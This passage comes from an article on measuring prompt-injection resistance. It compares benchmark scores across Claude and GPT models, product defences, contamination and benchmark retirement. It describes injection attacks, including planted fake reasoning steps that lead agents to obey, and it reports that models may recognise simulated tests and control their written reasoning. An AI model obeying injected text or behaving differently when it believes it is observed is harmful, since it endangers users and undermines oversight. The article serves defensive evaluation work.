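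That reading depends on what counts as an attempt. Anthropic says only that the score is the probability that an attacker finds a successful attack after a given number of attempts. With about 40 attacks per scenario, each attempt may use a new text from the pool or repeat the same one. Repeats would also hold down the 15-attempt rate. If each attack ran once, the 0.2% for Opus 5 is only about two successes in 1,130 attacks.

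Anthropic's browser test gives clearer evidence of clustering because it reports attempts and scenarios separately. The test made ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 3.7% of attempts. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, attacks would have broken about 40 scenarios, but they broke only 11. Sonnet 5, a smaller Claude model, behaved more like Model A. Attacks on it succeeded in 0.93% of attempts and broke nine scenarios, close to the 11 or 12 expected if the risk were even. In a test of agents that operate a screen, all of the successes against Opus 5 came from one of 14 scenarios. Fixing that one weakness would have brought the score to zero, so a team should check which scenarios the successes came from before deciding how to respond.

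### How well one test predicts another

The system cards for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 contain results for the same models on five injection tests, which allows a rough check of whether results on one test predict results on another. The fifth test is a one-week contest that Gray Swan and Anthropic held for the Sonnet 5 card, with 11 new scenarios and hidden model names. The models in the table ran with reasoning mode on and without the defences that Anthropic adds in its products.

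| Model | IPI benchmark, 15 attempts | Browser | Coding | Screen | Live contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.0% | 3.7% | 0.56% | 0.54% | Not yet held |
| Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 29.7% | 0.45% | 0.82% | Not included |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 31.5% | 7.03% | 7.14% | 0.19% |
| Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.93% | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.19% |

On the IPI benchmark, Mythos 5 did much better than Sonnet 5, but in the browser, attacks succeeded about 30 times as often against Mythos 5 as against Sonnet 5. Opus 4.8 had the worst result in three of the tests but tied for the best in the live contest. In that contest, attacks on coding succeeded more often against Opus 4.8 than against the model it tied with (0.41% versus 0.1%), while attacks on other tool use succeeded less often (0% versus 0.35%).

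Larger gaps between models are more consistent across tests. GPT-5.5 had an ASR of 20.8% on the IPI benchmark, far above both Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and 3.08% in the live contest, compared with their 0.19%. This agreement is useful evidence because the contest used new scenarios and attacks. But both tests reflect one company's style, so it shows only that results on Gray Swan's benchmark can predict results in a Gray Swan contest, at least when the models are far apart. For the mailbox team, a tenfold difference between two models will probably also appear in a different test, but a difference between 2% and 6% may not.

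### The model and the product

Anthropic's strongest defences, which it calls auto mode, combine detectors that scan incoming content for injected instructions with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Turning auto mode on cut the browser result from 3.7% to zero for Opus 5, from 29.7% to zero for Mythos 5, and from 31.5% to 0.08% for Opus 4.8. A buyer who saw only the figures with auto mode on couldn't tell Mythos 5 from Sonnet 5.

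Journalists have drawn different headlines from this kind of table. The Decoder based its headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, on the zero, although the article explains that this result holds only with auto mode. VentureBeat led its coverage of Opus 4.8 with the 31% from before the defences engaged. Both numbers are accurate. The zero matters to users of Anthropic's own browser product, while the rate without defences matters to a company that builds an agent on the bare model and has to supply its own defences. Users of Claude Cowork, the product in the test, never get the undefended version, because Cowork always runs at least the detectors.

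Zero successes in 129 browser scenarios is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3% of scenarios, by the rule of three from the section on statistics. Anthropic doesn't state whether the professional attackers who wrote the texts had practised against auto mode, and defences that look perfect against existing attacks have often failed once attackers adapted. The browser results also omit benign utility, so readers can't tell how often the classifier blocks something the user wanted. In the coding test, where only the detectors were on, attacks on Opus 5 still succeeded in 0.18% of attempts, with at least one success in 4 of the 40 scenarios.

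The obvious next step is to test whole products with public attackers. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Gray Swan is running a three-week public contest against production agent harnesses, sponsored by Beam's developer, Reflection, and other labs. OpenAI has tested its automated attacker, GPT-Red, against an AI-powered vending machine in its office. GPT-Red lacked full information about the machine's model and harness. An attacker without that information has to do some reconnaissance first, which participants in the IPI competition did not need to do.

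The mailbox team should run its 50 scenarios on both the bare model, to help choose between models, and the finished product, to help decide whether to release. If the product scores much better than the bare model, the team also needs to know which defence made the difference, because a later change to that defence could undo the improvement even if the model stays the same.

### What developers report about themselves

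Most published injection scores come from the company that sells the model, and that company also chooses the tests, settings and comparison models. The IPI benchmark is more independent than most because an outside firm built it with the British and American government institutes. But Anthropic proposed the original competition, and several developers helped design it. Anthropic also ran Claude without added safeguards but ran rival models through their public interfaces, which may include safeguards. If anything, this difference favours the rivals, so it can't explain Claude's lead.

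OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports results on a different set of 1,810 attacks, drawn from the early 2026 round and a further round in April. After 15 attempts per scenario, the ASR was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's 8.5% is not directly comparable with the 2.0% for Opus 5, because Sol's ASR after the same number of attempts was 20.0% in Anthropic's card. The April attacks may be harder to resist, or the two companies may have run Sol differently. Astra also ran with safeguards enabled and Opus 5 without. The results support only the conclusion that Astra resists these attacks much better than Sol does.

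The results differ again in OpenAI's internal test of indirect injections, where Sol resisted 96.23% of attacks and Astra 99.79% (ASRs of 3.77% and 0.21%). TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) also gives the internal ASRs for Sol's two sibling models, and their order is the reverse of the one on Gray Swan's attacks.

| Model | OpenAI's internal test | IPI benchmark, 15 attempts |
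|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

The internal differences are small and might be noise, but those on the IPI benchmark are large. A customer who picked Luna for its internal score would have picked the model that failed most often against the attacks people wrote for the competition.

### Real incidents as a criterion

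The most convincing evidence for a benchmark would be that products with lower scores suffer fewer successful attacks in real use. Neither the competition paper nor the injection results in the two companies' cards include that comparison, so they don't show that a lower ASR predicts fewer incidents. Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading their absolute rates as a measure of security in deployment.

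Plenty of evidence shows that prompt injection works on real products. Dziemian and colleagues cite demonstrations by the security researcher Johann Rehberger against Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT and the coding agent Devin. But researchers look for successful attacks to demonstrate, and nobody counts the failed attempts, so a collection of demonstrations can't provide a success rate to compare with a benchmark score.

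Even a complete list of incidents would be hard to interpret, because the number of incidents depends on how many attacks each product receives. Suppose one assistant receives 10,000 injected emails in a year and 2% succeed, while another receives 500 and 10% succeed. The first has 200 incidents and the second has 50, although attacks on the first succeed one-fifth as often. Popular products attract more attackers, and they may also have better monitoring, which makes more of their incidents visible. Victims often won't notice a well-concealed attack. A proper study would therefore have to record each product's benchmark score before release, count both the attacks that reached the product and those that succeeded, and cover enough products to calculate a meaningful correlation.

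The mailbox team can do a small version of this. It can send harmless injections, such as an instruction to add a certain word to a draft, to the real mailboxes of colleagues who consent, and compare the success rate with that of the same probes in the simulated mailbox. It can also collect the real injections that its product's filters catch and replay them against each model in the benchmark's harness. If the models rank in the same order on these as on the 300 probes, the benchmark's ranking holds for at least some attacks that the team didn't write. However, the collection will miss the attacks that the filters don't recognise, which are the ones that matter most.

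### How scores lose their meaning

A score can improve because a developer trained its model on the benchmark's attacks. Gray Swan guards against this by keeping most of the successful attacks private. It published 95 that had worked on Qwen but on no closed model, and it offers to run the rest on request. It also gives each participating developer the attacks that worked on that developer's own models. This helps developers fix weaknesses, but it makes later scores harder to interpret because developers may have trained new models on the previous round's attacks.

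Whether that counts as cheating depends on what the model learned. The most successful strategy in the first competition planted fake reasoning steps, written as if the agent had already decided to obey. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI claims that such attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Users are safer only if Sol now resists fake reasoning in any wording, rather than just recognising the texts it trained on. Many other attacks still worked, as Sol's 20% on the IPI benchmark shows.

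OpenAI describes two methods that help tell these cases apart, though it describes them for other kinds of test. In its fixed set of jailbreaks, half the prompts come from an attacker model that OpenAI didn't use to produce training data. When Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to exploit known software flaws, OpenAI worried about contamination and built a replacement from 20 more recently disclosed flaws, with June to August 2026 in its name. Text written after a model was trained can't have been in its training data, so the mailbox team should record when it wrote each probe.

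A model can also score low because it recognises that the mailbox is simulated, the same concern that arose with person-fit tests. OpenAI lists such awareness among the limitations of its alignment evaluations for Astra. It is worth searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but finding none is weak evidence that the model didn't recognise the test, since OpenAI also found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol had. A better check is to run the same probes in two mailboxes, one crude and one closely modelled on real correspondence. If the ASR is clearly higher in the realistic mailbox, recognition is a possible cause, and the result from that mailbox is more trustworthy.

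Finally, a benchmark's attacks go out of date. Gray Swan's earlier benchmark, Agent Red Teaming (ART), grew out of the competition in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. Claude models scored close to the maximum on it for several releases, and Anthropic stopped using it. Opus 4.8 was one of those models, yet 31.5% of attack attempts against it succeeded in the browser test, so its near-perfect ART score reflected the attacks' age more than the model's strength. OpenAI has also dropped two of its older injection tests because recent models saturated them.

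### Keeping the mailbox benchmark useful

The team can slow this decline by publishing only part of its benchmark. It might release 10 of the 50 scenarios as examples and keep the other 40 private. Comparing scores on the two parts can also reveal contamination. Suppose five older models average 12% on both parts, and a new model scores 2% on the public part and 11% on the private one. Because the older models show no such gap, the new model has probably seen the public probes or very similar ones. Every run on a hosted model still sends the private probes to the provider, so the team should use an account whose terms forbid training on its data, and keep a few scenarios back for a single final comparison.

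Each new version needs a date in its name and a list of changes. Gray Swan's competition has already run in six periods between late 2025 and August 2026, so "the IPI score" is ambiguous without a date. A new version should also keep some *anchor items*, which are probes that appear unchanged in both versions. If the mailbox team replaces 40 scenarios and keeps 10, it has 60 anchor probes. If a model's ASR rises from 10% on the old version to 16% on the new one but stays at 12% on the anchors, the new probes are harder. If its ASR on the anchors has also risen, the model or the harness has changed. Anchors would have shown why Sol's two scores differ if both companies had published their results on the attacks from the early 2026 round separately.

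Ten anchor scenarios can reveal only large shifts, and developers have had longer to learn them than any other part of the benchmark. The anchors should therefore be private, cover all six attack families and include both easy and hard probes. The team should also run two or three older models on the full new version, so readers can see how much of a change in scores comes from the test.

A rule for retiring the benchmark works best if the team writes it before it has a favourite result to protect. For the mailbox benchmark, the team might stop publishing rankings from a version when any of these things happens:

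- fewer than a quarter of the pairs of models differ after the correction for multiple comparisons;
- the private probes leak, or new models from more than one developer do much better on the public part than on the private part;
- outsiders who spend a day attacking the same scenarios succeed several times as often as the frozen texts;
- the product gains a tool or an entry point that the threat model doesn't include.

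The thresholds are a matter of judgement, and a team with few models may want looser ones. The outsiders' day is the most valuable of the four checks because only it can reveal a new attack family while every score still looks good. The outsiders will still miss some. OpenAI reports that, on a copy of the first Gray Swan competition, GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human attackers did so in 13%.

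A retired set can still serve as a regression test. OpenAI reruns old jailbreaks on new models to check that they still fail, and the mailbox team can do the same with its old probes before each release. A low score on these probes is no longer strong evidence of security, but a sudden rise means something has broken.
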